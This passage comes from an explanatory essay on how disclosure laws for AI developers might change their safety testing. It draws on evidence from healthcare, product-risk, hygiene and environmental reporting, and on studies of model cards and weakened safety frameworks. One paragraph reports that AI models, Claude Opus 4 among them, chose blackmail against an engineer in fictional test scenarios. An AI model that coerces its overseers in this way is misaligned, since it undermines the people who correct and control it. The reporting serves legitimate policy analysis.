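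*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994, using records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The study followed about 1.8 million heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because a sample of surgical patients alone would have missed those whom surgeons turned away. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit.

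After the report cards appeared, the patients who received bypasses in the two states were healthier than those who had received them before. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to other states. Heart attack patients had no such fall in costs. Surgeons performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but only on those who had not been in hospital during the previous year.

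Patients who had been in hospital during the previous year did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points; among all heart attack patients, that share was about 9 percent. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. Deaths rose by 0.8 points if the New York reports are assumed to have taken effect in 1993, but did not change significantly if the assumed year is 1991. Healthier patients benefited only slightly.

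Yet the death rate among people who had bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found a similar fall and credited the report cards with improving care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the choice of healthier patients. In a survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass.

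The report cards also had benefits. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them, and some poorly rated hospitals changed how they worked. According to the study, which covers at most the first four years, the long-run effect could be positive.

They also suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and the study found no robust evidence that doctors there avoided sick patients. The equivalent for AI would be a report on every model a company uses, including those it never releases, so the company could not improve its record by keeping a worrying model internal.

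### Why a duty to report can reduce testing

A company can report only what it knows. In the United States, people who sell older homes must tell buyers about any lead paint they know of, but they don't have to test for it. A seller who has never tested may have nothing to disclose.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and hide bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silent firms but can't tell whether they have bad results or never tested, so a firm with a dangerous product does better by staying silent.

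A duty to disclose test results makes testing less attractive to firms. They can no longer hide a bad result, and a firm that hasn't tested no longer looks suspicious, because customers know it would have had to reveal any bad news.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can increase harm. Suppose each firm's product is equally likely to do no harm or 8 units of harm per item. The firm sells 6 items if customers know the product is safe, 2 if they know it is dangerous and 4 if nobody knows. Its profit is the square of its sales. Half of the firms can test their product at a cost of 8, and the other half cannot.

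If firms must disclose their test results, a firm that tests earns 36 if the result is good and 4 if it is bad, which averages 12 after subtracting the cost of the test. It would earn 16 without testing, so no firm tests. If disclosure is voluntary, customers expect 5.3 units of harm per item from a firm that discloses nothing, so that firm earns only 11.1. A firm that tests can disclose a good result and earn 36, or withhold a bad one and earn 11.1. This averages 15.6 after subtracting the cost of the test, which is more than the 11.1 it would earn without testing, so every firm that can test does.

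| Rule | Firms that test | Average harm per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | Half | 13.3 |
| Firms must disclose any results they have | None | 16 |
| Firms that can test must do so and disclose the results | Half | 12 |

The duty to disclose raises harm by a fifth on its own but reduces it if firms must also test. Polinsky and Shavell use a broader measure that also includes customers' gains from the products and the cost of the tests. By that measure, the duty alone scores 24 in this example, required testing with disclosure 23 and voluntary disclosure 22. They prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better, depending on the market.

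They also note that required testing would solve the problem if regulators knew exactly which tests to require, but in practice regulators' knowledge is limited. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists fire but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A list of required AI tests could have similar gaps, and companies might neglect the dangers it left out.

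Unlike the EU, California mostly lets large developers decide which tests to promise in their safety frameworks. A company can therefore promise fewer tests, which leaves it with fewer results to summarise and fewer promises it could break.

### What readers conclude from a safety report

A safety report can mislead people even if every statement in it is true. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluator who estimates how dangerous an AI model is from the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level they cover, the chance of finding that a model has passed a given threshold is

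1 − exp(−sw),

where s is the sensitivity of the tests and w is the range they cover between the threshold and the model's true level.

Suppose the model's true level is 10, the threshold is 6 and s is 0.5. Tests that cover the whole range have an 86 percent chance of showing that the model is past the threshold. If the company drops the tests for levels above 7, the chance falls to 39 percent. The company could then honestly report that it had found nothing above the threshold, and many readers would take this as evidence that the model was safe.

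A company that reports a problem can also look worse than a rival that never tested for it. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario, and the press covered the story widely. A month later, Anthropic published a similar test of models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

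Someone who read only the companies' own reports in May might have thought the problem was unique to Claude. But Anthropic's sales kept growing rapidly that year, so its honesty does not seem to have hurt its business much.

### Disclosure schemes that worked

Restaurant hygiene grades are a popular example of successful disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found that the result for illness did not hold with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and illness later fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

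In an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections, Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. In New York, the visible task of grading drew the regulator's own inspectors away from more serious hazards, because they spent time on disputes over grades.

American factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. Reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when their figures were published went on to cut emissions more than others in their industry.

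However, factories mostly estimate these figures themselves. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) found that large drops in reported air emissions did not always match readings from government monitors. Factories also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a certain amount of it. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from missing data, although much of it was probably real.

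The evidence from drinking water is stronger. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to tell customers each year about contaminants and violations, and the larger ones have had to mail them a report. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) found that this requirement reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent among larger utilities in Massachusetts. Federal law also requires utilities to test their water, so they can't avoid finding contamination by not testing. But Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found signs that some took extra bacteria samples to avoid a violation, since additional clean samples lower the share that test positive.

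### What AI developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's by 14.

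The fall in the average overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also changed the questions and added companies. In 2024, they scored only companies that submitted a report, but in 2025 they gathered the information themselves for six companies that did not submit one. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025.

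Companies commonly published test results but said much less about their training data, computing power and how people used their models. They often described their tests too briefly for outsiders to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The index measures openness, so IBM's high score does not show that its models are safer than Anthropic's or Google's.

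*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards describe the AI model but omit the rest of the system, including security measures such as access controls and activity logs. Some omissions come from old templates. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card, proposed in 2019, had no separate place for safety evaluations.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reports on social effects, such as bias and harmful content, became less frequent and less detailed over their successive models. Developers covered sensitive content most consistently, but only 8 percent of their reports discussed the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. These findings do not show that testing declined, because a company may continue to run a test after it stops publishing its results.

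Monitoring internal models, the hidden task in the first example, is also where companies have the least guidance on what to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers describe what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. The list is partly meant for the confidential reports that American state laws and the EU code require.

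### The first disclosures under the new laws

Nobody seems to have published a systematic assessment of the first reports filed under SB 53 or the EU code. The most detailed reports are confidential, but outsiders can examine the published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that scoring the frameworks against detailed criteria helps regulators check whether companies meet the law and shows each company what to improve.

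Companies often revise their frameworks, and readers may not notice what was removed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these documents. Of the substantive changes, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. In 64 percent of cases, the company's account of the revision did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction. The figure was 30 percent under a more lenient standard that only required the account to mention the type of commitment. Companies were less likely to identify changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

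A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results. No other person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Developers were revising their frameworks before the laws took effect, so the study does not show that legal duties caused them to promise less.

California and the EU require companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but not to list every change. Zhu recommends requiring such a list. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of recent revisions to its main safety policy, which show every change in wording. But it has removed three earlier versions of a separate document on legal compliance from its website, so readers can't check Anthropic's description of what changed.

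Companies may also ignore a disclosure duty altogether. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that ignoring California's training-data law could be rational, because the law has no clear means of enforcement and a company that revealed its data sources could face expensive copyright or privacy claims.

There is some evidence that AI companies have reduced testing, but not because of disclosure laws. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

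The idea that disclosure laws lead AI developers to neglect safety work that outsiders cannot see, or to run fewer tests, is still a prediction based on theory and on experience in other industries. To test it, researchers would need to know how many staff and how much computing power each developer assigned to each safety task before and after the laws took effect. California and New York do not require companies to publish either figure.
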